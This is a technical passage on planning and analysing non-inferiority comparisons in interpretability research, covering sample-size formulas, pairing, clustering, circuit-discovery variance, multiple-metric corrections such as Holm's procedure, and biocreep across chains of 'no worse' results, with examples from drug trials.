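To plan an experiment, researchers need to know how many runs would give a method that really is non-inferior a good chance of passing. With n runs of each method, the estimated loss has a standard error of s√(2/n). The method passes if its estimated loss plus z₁₋α standard errors is below the margin. For this to happen with probability 1 − β, the true loss has to be z₁₋α + z₁₋β standard errors below the margin. Solving for n gives

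n = 2s²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (M − d)²

- n is the number of independent runs of each method.
- s is the standard deviation between runs of the same method, assumed equal for both methods.
- M is the margin.
- d is the true loss from switching to the new method, which must be smaller than M.
- α is the chance of passing a method whose true loss equals M. For a two-sided 95% interval it is 0.025, and z₁₋α is 1.96.
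- β is the chance of failing a method whose true loss is d. For the usual 80% power it is 0.2, and z₁₋β is 0.84.

Drug trials use the same formula. *Fimasartan versus perindopril with and without diuretics*, a trial of two blood-pressure drugs in elderly patients, assumed a standard deviation of 13 mm Hg, a margin of 5 mm Hg and no true difference. The formula gave 107 patients per group, and the enrolment target was 119 per group to allow for dropouts.

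For probing with one latent, the margin from the last section is 0.005, and Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.009 between evaluations of one SAE. If the two methods are truly equal, the formula gives 2 × 0.009² × 7.85 / 0.005², or about 51 runs of each method. On sae-probes with five latents, the standard deviation was 0.002, so about 3 runs of each would be enough if the same margin were justified there. Justifying it would require a separate null baseline, since the trained SAE's lead may differ on that metric.

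The formula gives a slightly too small sample size for small experiments because it uses the normal distribution instead of Student's t. Correcting for this raises 51 to 52 and 3 to 4. The difference matters more in the second case, where three runs would give a power of only about 63%.

These numbers are also based on the assumption that the new method performs as well as the old one. Schumi and Wittes note that planners of drug trials usually make the same assumption, and that a trial needs considerably fewer patients if the new drug is slightly better. In interpretability, the new method is often an approximation of the old one, so it is more likely to be slightly worse. The table shows how a small true loss changes the numbers in the probing example, before the small-sample correction.

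| True loss d | Runs per method if s = 0.009 | Runs per method if s = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 (slightly better) | 36 | 2 |
| 0 | 51 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 80 | 4 |
| 0.0025 (half the margin) | 204 | 11 |
| 0.004 | 1,272 | 63 |

A method whose true loss is half the margin is non-inferior, but a group that planned for 51 runs would have only about a 29% chance of passing the test with such a method. Failing would then be weak evidence that the method is inferior.

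These runs measure only evaluation noise, so even 51 of them would support a claim about these two SAEs only. For a claim about the training method, s has to include variation between training seeds. If the standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is the spread between training runs, the formula gives about 425 training runs for each method. At 12 hours per SAE, one comparison at one layer would take around 10,000 GPU-hours. An estimate from three seeds could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even with half the spread, each method would need more than 100 training runs.

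The original SAE example requires fewer runs because its margin is wider. With a standard deviation of about 3.9 points between training runs and a margin of 3 points, the group needed 27 training runs of each method but did only five.

### Pairing

Researchers can often reduce the number of runs by pairing them, so that each run of the new method shares its random conditions with one run of the old method. They then analyse the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs is

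n = 2s²(1 − ρ)(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (M − d)²

In the probing example, pairing reduces the number needed from 51 runs of each method to 26 pairs if the correlation is 0.5, and to 6 pairs (8 with the small-sample correction) if it is 0.9. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found in an economic simulation that pairing narrows the interval when scores under the same seed are positively correlated. With no correlation, pairing works about as well as independent runs.

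Giving two programs the same seed does not guarantee any correlation. Krishnamachari warns that they may use random numbers in a different order and end up with different data. It is safer to generate the data once and give it to both. Two SAEs can train on the same activations in the same order, and probes built on them can use the same training and test texts.

Pairing on test texts is nearly always worthwhile, since some texts are hard for every method. Pairing on training seeds may do little if the two methods respond to a seed in unrelated ways, and a small pilot would show whether they do. In either case, researchers should fix the seeds in advance. *Memory or a Clock?* used a rule, recorded in a plan file before the runs, that produced all 30 training seeds, including the three from the pilot, so nobody could drop an unlucky seed later.

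### Clusters

Prompts often come in groups whose scores resemble each other, such as prompts from the same template or texts from the same dataset. If each group has m prompts and two scores from the same group have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With 1,000 prompts from 10 templates and a correlation of just 0.1, the factor is 10.9. The experiment is then about as informative as one with 92 independent prompts, and an interval that ignores the templates is less than a third of the correct width.

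Resampling whole clusters gives a more accurate interval. For a claim about datasets, researchers draw datasets at random with replacement, keep all the prompts in each one, and recalculate the loss. They repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Krishnamachari cautions that these intervals are too narrow with fewer than about eight clusters. In that case, he prefers a t interval calculated from the cluster averages, if the data are roughly normal. Resampling would therefore suit the 113 datasets of sae-probes but not the 5 of ordinary sparse probing.

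More seeds can't make up for too few datasets, because every seed is run on the same data, with whatever is unusual about it. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, found an example in seizure detection from brain recordings. A common way of splitting the data leaves only two patients for testing. On this split, a model called BIOT did 35.8 points better when it started from random weights than when it started from pretrained ones. When they rotated which patients were in the test set, the advantage disappeared (−2.8 points in one version of the analysis and +0.2 in another).

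For a second model, they measured the gain from an extra training step on the original split. Across five seeds it was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04. This interval is narrow, but it covers only variation between seeds for the same two patients. For claims about other patients, they averaged the seeds within each of five rotations and calculated the interval from the five averages. They widened that interval because the rotations shared some training patients and so were not fully independent.

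### How much circuits vary

Deciding what to count can be hard, as in circuit discovery. Its output is a set of *edges*, the connections through which one component of a model passes information to another. Researchers usually compare two circuits by their overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Overlap ranges from 0, when the circuits share no edges, to 1, when they are identical.

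Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the prompts change. They used three small language models and three standard tasks: working out which person in a sentence receives an object, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

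| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not fully comparable because the paraphrases did not cover the verb task, where one model's circuits were wrong about 75% of the time. Still, an overlap of 0.561 after resampling alone is low. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

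Some of this variation is real and some comes from the method. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate these effects quickly, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Because the circuit is built from the top-scoring edges, small differences in these noisy scores produce different circuits.

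Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the years task, one configuration produced a circuit of 10 edges and another produced one of 28. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with circuit errors of 0.20 and 0.19.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, showed that a better method can reduce the variation that comes from resampling. EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP, takes an unweighted average of the gradients at many steps between two inputs. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how far the activation moves during it. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit in each and compared all six pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's in the four models they tested. Because the six overlaps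 come from only four circuits, their spread understates the uncertainty.

The wording of prompts can matter more than their number. In one study, researchers searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. For a claim about verb agreement in general, the effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of templates than to the number of prompts.

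In one case, the difference clearly affected what the circuit did. Wu, Tonin and Cevher applied a circuit found on one prompt to another, where the full model favoured a plural verb by 0.12 in probability. With the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured a singular verb by 0.22. The overlap between the two prompts' circuits was 0.126.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with low overlap reflect different mechanisms, using a task where the model has to continue a sequence of words it has already seen. They varied how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of five Pythia models and each condition, they drew three datasets and searched for a circuit in each, which gave 75 circuits. The last column of the table compares a circuit's accuracy on test data from another draw of the same band with its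 accuracy on test data from its own draw.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on another draw, relative to its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the gap was statistically significant in every model. In Pythia-1.4b, the overlap was 0.366 between bands and only 0.385 within a band. Someone who had extracted one circuit per band would have seen only the first figure and might have concluded that rare and common words use different mechanisms.

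Makou and colleagues have evidence beyond equal accuracy that the circuits work the same way. Equal accuracy alone would not prove this. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping internal representations between bands also left the computation intact. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference. A claim of "no difference" needs this kind of positive control. The study could still miss a small difference, since the transfer test had 80% power only for accuracy advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

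The two studies are compatible because templates, unlike frequency bands, change the prompt's structure. Together they suggest testing whether a circuit still works on the other condition's prompts before drawing conclusions from its overlap.

To show that a faster discovery method is no worse than the standard one, the group should therefore compare how well the two methods' circuits reproduce the model's behaviour on new prompts. If overlap matters too, the group should first measure how much the circuits from two runs of the standard method overlap. On Pythia-1.4b, a fast method whose circuits overlapped the standard ones by 0.38 would match them about as well as two runs of the standard method match each other.

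Models also need to be analyzed separately. Across all of Makou and colleagues' circuits, the correlation between a circuit's size relative to its model and the share of edges common to every condition was 0.96. Within single models, it averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation reflected differences between the five models, so its sample size was five models, not 75 circuits.

### When the runs cost too much

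Makou and colleagues' full extraction took about 736 GPU-hours, so they stopped at three draws per condition. Many groups won't have enough compute for the number of draws the formula gives.

A less noisy metric may solve the problem, since halving s cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. Sometimes changing the calculation is enough. A common score for circuits divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, so it becomes very large on prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero. Suppose the model's effects on two prompts are 0.50 and 0.01, and the circuit's are 0.45 and 0.03. The errors are 10% and 200%, which average 105%. Adding up the effects before dividing gives an error of about 6%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher recommend this second calculation because the extreme errors come mostly from the division, not from bad circuits.

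A metric that is steadier because it is lenient is no help. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the method did not select. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the accuracy of an incomplete circuit by 22 to 85 points. Methods that select quite different connections could all score well on such a test, so a new metric has to pass the same check as the old one, with a null baseline and a degraded method.

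If no better metric exists, the group can narrow its claim to match the units it has. With one trained SAE of each kind and many evaluations, it can say that these two SAEs differ by less than the margin on these datasets, at this layer of this model. That result is enough for people who plan to use those SAEs. The title and abstract should make the same narrow claim.

Widening the margin to fit the budget doesn't solve the problem, because the margin could then exceed the comparator's whole advantage over the null baseline. If neither a better metric nor a narrower claim works, the verdict should be "non-inferiority not shown", reported with the interval. Johny and Sankoorikal did this in their seizure study. Twelve of their 18 comparisons met the test for equivalence within 3 points, and they labelled the other six "not resolved" instead of counting them as further evidence of no difference.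 A later group can use those intervals to work out how many more patients or seeds it would need.

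## Testing many metrics, variants and comparators

The tests described so far compare one new method with one comparator on one score. Most interpretability papers report several scores, and many groups try several versions of their method before choosing one to publish. More comparisons can make a false claim of parity more likely or a true one harder to support, depending on what the group claims.

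Suppose a group scores an SAE that needs less compute than the comparator on eight metrics and sets a margin for each. Each test has a 2.5% chance of passing an SAE whose true loss on that metric equals the margin, and a 90% chance of passing one that is as good as the comparator. The table shows the chances across all eight metrics if their results are independent.

| Claim | Highest chance of a false claim | Chance that an equally good SAE succeeds |
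|---|---|---|
| No worse on every metric | 2.5% | 0.9⁸ = 43% |
| No worse on at least one metric | 1 − 0.975⁸ = 18% | Almost 100% |

### No worse on every metric

This claim is false if the new SAE is worse by the margin or more on even one metric. Suppose this happens on causal editing. The group will then make the false claim only if all eight tests pass, and the causal-editing test passes at most 2.5% of the time. So the group can use an ordinary 95% interval for each metric, without correcting for multiple tests. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. TOST and the three-arm comparison work the same way.

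Requiring success on every outcome reduces a trial's power. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calls outcomes that must all succeed "co-primary endpoints". A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, its chance of success on both is only 64%. The FDA therefore advises caution about using more than two, and it does not let companies recover the lost power by raising the allowed error rate from 5% to 6% or 7%.

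The group needs about 97% power on each test to have an 80% chance of passing all eight, which takes about 1.4 times as many runs as 90% power. Requiring all eight passes reduces the overall chance of success less if SAEs that score well on one metric tend to score well on the others. In that case, 90% power on each test gives between a 43% and a 90% chance of passing all eight.

Before seeing any results, the group should also drop metrics that the claim doesn't need. SAEBench's metrics often disagree about which SAE is better, and a single noisy metric such as TPP could make the claim fail.

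The same reasoning applies to several comparators. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could have claimed that their glass-box model was non-inferior to all nine alternatives without correcting for nine tests. They corrected anyway, which also let them make a separate claim about each alternative.

### No worse on at least one metric

A group that tests eight metrics and reports whichever tests succeed has an 18% chance of at least one false success. With ten metrics, the chance is 22%. These figures assume independent results, and positive correlation between the metrics lowers them.

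Sometimes success on one metric is enough. The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that would be worth having if it either closed wounds faster or reduced scarring. An SAE that is no worse for probing might likewise be useful even if it is poor for steering. But if any one success would count, researchers have to correct for the number of tests.

The simplest correction is the Bonferroni method, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. With eight metrics, each test gets 0.025/8, or about 0.003, which corresponds to a 99.4% interval instead of a 95% one. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and passes at least as many metrics. It works in steps:

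1. Put the p-values in order from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, where α is the total error rate and m is the number of tests.
3. If it is below α/m, compare the next with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That metric and all the later ones fail too.

The table applies it to invented results for four metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 100, with a margin of 3 points and a standard error of 1. The p-value is for the null hypothesis that the new SAE scores at least 3 points below the existing one.

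| Metric | Estimated loss | p-value | Holm threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.2 | 0.0026 | 0.025/4 = 0.0063 | Non-inferior |
| Probing | 0.55 | 0.0071 | 0.025/3 = 0.0083 | Non-inferior |
| Autointerp | 0.7 | 0.0107 | 0.025/2 = 0.0125 | Non-inferior |
| Causal editing | 1.1 | 0.0287 | 0.025 | Non-inferiority not shown |

The Bonferroni method would compare all four with 0.0063 and pass only reconstruction.

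Holm's procedure can relax the threshold without raising the overall error rate. Suppose the new SAE is worse by the margin on k of the metrics. When the procedure first passes one of these by mistake, all k are still among the metrics left to test, so the threshold is at most α/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls below α/k is at most k × α/k, which is α. This holds however the metrics are correlated.

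The correct verdict depends on which claim the group chose in advance. With the results in the table, "no worse on every metric" fails because of causal editing. If all four p-values had been 0.02, that claim would have succeeded, since each is below 0.025, but none of the metrics would have passed Holm's procedure. Holm's procedure is stricter because it lets the group report any subset of metrics that passes, whereas the claim about every metric succeeds only if all four pass.

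### What an average hides

Many papers avoid the problem by averaging their metrics and testing the average. This needs no correction because there is only one test, but the average can hide a large loss. Suppose the new SAE gains 3 points on reconstruction, 2 on probing and 2 on autointerp, but loses 11 on causal editing. Its average loss is 1 point. With the same standard errors and independent results, the confidence interval for the average loss extends to about 2 points, well below a margin of 3. The SAE would pass the test even though it would be much worse for someone who wanted to use it for steering.

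An average over more metrics can hide a larger loss on one of them. If the new method loses L points on one of K metrics and nothing on the rest, its average loss is L/K. With eight metrics and a margin of 3 points, it could lose almost 24 points on one metric and still have an average loss below the margin.

Drug trials have the same difficulty with composite endpoints, which count an event when a patient has any one of several outcomes. In RENAAL, a trial of a drug for diabetic kidney disease, the composite was a doubling of blood creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease or death. Doublings of creatinine made up 52% of the first events, and deaths 29%. The FDA warns that a drug could improve a composite through its least serious component while making a more serious one worse, so it wants investigators to report each component separately.

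An average across metrics can hide large differences between attribution methods. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, presented LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that compares 17 of these methods on 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation follows the model's behaviour. On images, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a neutral input and the real one, tied with LRP Attention, which uses the attention weights inside a transformer. Both had an average faithfulness rank of 7.5 (1 is best), but their ranks on four of the metrics were very different.

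| Faithfulness metric | Integrated Gradients | LRP Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 4 | 16 |
| IROF | 6 | 16 |
| Pixel Flipping | 10 | 1 |
| ROAD | 12 | 1 |
| Average of all eleven | 7.5 | 7.5 |

LRP Attention would have looked far better in a paper that used only ROAD and far worse in one that used only Faithfulness Correlation. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The faithfulness metrics did so significantly in only 44% of cases. They may still have agreed moderately in the other 56%, since eleven ranks are too few to detect moderate agreement reliably.

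Metrics that agree can also mislead. The three metrics for complexity, meaning how concise an explanation is, agreed in every case. But Klein and colleagues suspect all three share a fault, because they treat each pixel separately and so score a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region.

Their solution is to use many metrics and report the spread of ranks alongside the average. The spread would have distinguished the two tied methods, whose ranks had standard deviations of 3.8 and 6.0. But ranks cannot support a non-inferiority claim because they do not show how much worse a method is, and a method one place behind its comparator could be worse by 0.1 points or by 10.

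### One primary metric and floors for the rest

A better plan is to choose the metric closest to the intended use as the primary one and to set a wider margin, or floor, on each of the others. The group claims non-inferiority only if the new method passes on the primary metric and stays above every floor. Because the claim requires every test to pass, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons.

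Wider margins also preserve most of the power. Suppose the standard error is 1 on each of eight independent metrics and the two SAEs are equally good. With a margin of 3, the new SAE has an 85% chance of passing each test, but only a 27% chance of passing all eight. If the margin is 3 on the primary metric and 6 on the other seven, the chance of passing all eight is still about 85%. The SAE that lost 11 points on causal editing would still almost certainly fail.

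Like any margin, a floor must not exceed M1, the comparator's advantage over a null baseline on that metric.

Another option is to combine the requirements within each answer before averaging across answers, as AxBench's steering score does. Very fluent answers to some prompts then can't make up for incoherent answers to others.

### Non-inferiority first, superiority second

A claim about a cheaper method usually has two parts, that its quality is no worse and that its cost is lower. Both have to succeed, so the group can test each at the usual level. Testing the quality score for non-inferiority and then for superiority also needs no correction, but for a different reason. The interval can't lie wholly below zero without also lying below M, so superiority can never succeed where non-inferiority fails. There are three cases:

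- If the true loss is M or more, both claims are false. The group makes a false claim only if the non-inferiority test passes, which happens at most 2.5% of the time.
- If the true loss is between zero and M, non-inferiority is true and only superiority can be a false claim. That also happens at most 2.5% of the time.
- If the new method is better, both claims are true.

This pattern doesn't hold with a second metric. Suppose the group shows non-inferiority on probing and then tests both superiority on probing and non-inferiority on causal editing. If neither claim is true, the group has two chances of a false positive, and the total error rate can approach 5%. The group can either split the 2.5% between the two tests or run them in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. The drawback of a fixed order is that results after a failure don't count, however strong they are. In the FDA's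 example, the first test has p = 0.59, so the second doesn't count even though its p-value is 0.001.

The European Medicines Agency treats superiority as the last step in shrinking the margin to zero. Reading a bound off the end of an interval likewise amounts to testing smaller and smaller margins until one fails. This is harmless with a single metric, but it can raise the overall error rate if the plan also includes tests on other metrics, so the agency wants such steps in the plan from the start.

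More often, groups set out to beat the standard SAE, fail, and then consider claiming parity. This is statistically safe if they fixed a margin of 3 beforehand, because both claims are checked against the same confidence interval and the order of the checks doesn't matter. If they choose the margin afterwards, they can always set it just beyond the end of the interval, so passing is no evidence of parity.

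Switching from a superiority claim to a non-inferiority claim needs more than a margin fixed in time. The FDA accepts evidence of non-inferiority from a superiority trial only if the trial also had the other features of a non-inferiority trial, including assay sensitivity. The European draft calls the switch "rarely acceptable" once a trial has begun, partly because the comparator may be unsuitable. This concern applies strongly to interpretability, where a group trying to beat an older method has little incentive to tune it well. Another of the draft's reasons is that sloppy work usually weakens a claim of superiority but can help a claim of parity. Groups that hope to beat a comparator should therefore set a margin and check the benchmark's sensitivity at the start, in case they need to fall back on non-inferiority.

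### Choices that the results table leaves out

A paper that reports one comparison on one metric can still be the result of many tests. Suppose a group tries three layers, four levels of sparsity (how many latents are active at once) and two sets of prompts, for a total of 24 comparisons, and publishes the one in which its method does best. If the comparisons were independent and the method were truly worse by the margin in all of them, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. Trying five variants of the method in each would make 120 comparisons and raise the chance to 95%. Real comparisons share models and data, so the true figures are lower, but readers who see only the published comparison can't tell how much lower.

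Selection also distorts the estimate. In the five-run example at the start, the standard deviation between training runs was about 3.9 points, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 1.7. If a group tests ten equally good variants with five runs each, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.7 points too high on average. Comparing it with the lowest-scoring of three equally good comparators adds about 1.5 points. The new method would then appear about 4.2 points better than it is, which exceeds the margin of 3.

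The choice of metric can matter just as much. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares three attribution methods on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn to see how the prediction changes. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE blanks out the other words. The metrics also alter the text and measure how the model responds. The table shows one such metric with three ways of altering the text. Higher is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

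| How the metric alters the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the words ranked most important | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces those words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blanks out the words ranked unimportant | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method ranked first when the metric altered the text in much the same way as the method did. Some gaps are small, such as Marg's lead of 0.013, but HEDGE went from last to first. Ju and colleagues chose the third version to favour HEDGE, which shows how easily a group could do the same for its own method.

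Settings can also change what researchers conclude about a model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in circuit discovery, including how to remove a component, how to score a circuit and how large a circuit may be. Every option came from a published implementation. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to work out which person in a sentence receives an object. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

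In 73.2% of pairs, the two combinations gave different statements. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers (41% of circuits), followed by the late layers (28%). No single choice explained the disagreement.

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |
| How to remove a component | 70.1% |
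| How to score a circuit | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last row, 27.1%, is the best measure of disagreement about where the behaviour arises, because much of the 73.2% comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38% of pairs, so the discovered circuits carry some information. But disagreement varied widely with circuit size. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, all led to the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

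The disagreement might be harmless if the circuits worked the same way, as Makou and colleagues found when they varied only the words in the prompts. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts, and found hardly more agreement than their accuracy alone would produce. This is good evidence that many of the circuits are not interchangeable. The evidence is weaker for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and so differed only in their occasional mistakes. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the study covers one model and one task, and over half of the surviving circuits came from one scoring method.

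Mahale did not compare discovery methods with each other, but a group that claims two of them perform equally well under one combination of settings should expect readers to ask about other combinations.

### Selecting on one set of tasks and confirming on another

Correcting for every choice is rarely practical, because few groups keep a complete count of what they tried. Groups can instead split their tasks into two sets before starting. On the first set, they can try any layers, sparsity levels and variants. They then fix one version of the new method, one comparator and one analysis, and run the non-inferiority test once on the second set. Any luck in the first set's results doesn't carry over to the second, so the usual 95% interval is valid again.

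Selecting on some datasets and confirming on the rest can widen the interval less than correcting for multiple comparisons. Suppose a group uses 38 of the 113 sae-probes datasets for selection and the other 75 for confirmation. If most of the variation is between datasets, the final interval is about 23% wider than it would be with all 113. A Bonferroni correction for 24 comparisons would make the interval from all 113 datasets 57% wider.

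Bin Tareaf and colleagues followed this approach with their prediction models. They tuned each model on validation data and used the test data only once for each combination of model, survey items and data split. They then applied the models unchanged to 430,755 people surveyed the following year. The AUC changed by no more than 0.002, less than half their margin of 0.005.

If a variant won because of a lucky training seed, the same trained SAE will probably do well on the second set of tasks too. To support a claim about the training method, the group therefore has to retrain the chosen variant with new seeds.

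The second set also has to differ from the first in whatever way the claim covers. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked eight attribution methods on several image models and datasets. The rankings often changed with the model, the dataset or the order of pixel removal, but stayed much the same between checkpoints from a single training run. A later checkpoint of the same model would therefore be a poor test of whether a result holds for other models. Klein and colleagues, however, found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures with the same type of input, so how much rankings vary probably depends on the methods and metrics compared.

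New tasks do not correct a biased comparison. A badly tuned comparator will be weak on the second set too, and a metric that resembles the new method will still favour it. The group should give the comparator as many attempts on the first set as the new method gets, and take its best version into the final test. If the new method then fails, the group can improve it, but will need a third set of tasks to test the result.

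## How a series of "no worse" results can lead to a worse method

A method that passes a non-inferiority test may become the standard that the next method is tested against. Each test then limits only the loss relative to the previous method, so small losses can add up until the original method's advantage is gone. In medicine this is called biocreep. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes it as the concern that each generation of drugs becomes the active control for the next, until regulators approve drugs that work no better than a placebo (FDA Law Blog, *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies*, 2010).

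In probing with one latent at layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored about 0.03 higher than an SAE with frozen random directions. Suppose researchers set a margin of 0.015, half of that lead, and use it to compare each new method with the one before. Three successive methods each score 0.01 lower than their predecessor. Each passes because its loss is within the margin, but the third does no better than random directions.

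Researchers could instead recalculate the margin each time, so that a new method has to keep at least half of the latest comparator's advantage. The advantage then never reaches zero, but it can still shrink quickly.

| Accepted successors | Advantage left if each loses 0.01 | Advantage left if each keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00375 (one eighth) |

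If each successor keeps a fraction f of the previous method's advantage, then after k successors a fraction f^k of the original advantage remains. To keep half of the original advantage, each successor has to keep at least 79% of the previous method's advantage over three steps, or at least 93% over ten.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A method that loses 0.01 is non-inferior at a margin of 0.015, so a better experiment is more likely to pass it. The table shows the chances of passing for methods that lose two-thirds of the margin, if the experiments are independent. The first row is for an experiment with 80% power to pass a method that is exactly as good as its comparator.

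| Number of runs | Chance that one such method passes | Chance that three in a row pass |
|---|---|---|
| As planned for 80% power | 15% | 0.4% |
| Four times as many | 46% | 10% |
| Nine times as many | 80% | 51% |

More runs help protect against a wrong verdict on one method, but a series of correct "no worse" verdicts can still add up to a larger loss than anyone agreed to accept.

### When losses add up

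A chain of tests need not drift downwards, because some new methods are better than their comparators and the test removes many of the worse ones. What happens depends on the methods that people submit to it. Suppose that their true losses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that each experiment has a standard error SE. The average true loss among the methods that pass is

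μ − (τ² / √(τ² + SE²)) × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (M − 1.96 SE − μ) / √(τ² + SE²)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. The table is based on a margin of 3 points, a standard error of 1, and the assumption that each new method's loss is relative to the latest comparator.

| Average loss of the methods tested | Standard deviation between them | Average loss of those that pass | After three accepted successors |
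|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.9 | 2.8 points better |
| 1 | 2 | −0.4 | 1.2 points better |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 points worse |

In the second and third rows, the typical new method is a point worse than its comparator. If the new methods vary a lot, the test still selects enough good ones to raise the average. If they are all slightly worse by similar amounts, the test can do little to select better ones, and the losses accumulate.

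Interpretability research could easily be in the third situation. Edge attribution patching, for example, is already an approximation. One group might then approximate it further, and another might do the same with fewer gradient steps. Each shortcut would probably lose a little accuracy, and hardly any would gain much.

### Simulated chains of drug trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of eleven trials to see how often biocreep would lead to the approval of useless drugs. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on placebo had harmful events at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each with a new drug drawn at random from a population of possible drugs. A new drug passed if, by the synthesis method, it kept at least half of the comparator's effect. Everson-Stewart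 and Emerson called a drug ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug, and harmful if the rate on placebo was lower than the rate on the drug. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of settings.

The table shows the worst result under each condition, for trials that stopped after 100 events.

| Condition | Series with an ineffective drug approved | Series with a harmful drug approved |
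|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect is constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Effects vary at random between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Effects decline steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Effects decline, and new drugs resemble the latest standard | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| Effects decline, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the comparator | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| All three problems together | 44.0% | 35.9% |

(The paper's text gives 48% for the worst case of ineffective drugs, but its results table has no figure above 44.0%.)

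Biocreep was rare when effects were constant. The 6.0% comes from a pessimistic setting in which the typical new drug was much weaker than the original. In the settings with stronger new drugs, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 0.6% of series. Larger trials, with 500 events, lowered the worst figure from 6.0% to 1.0%.

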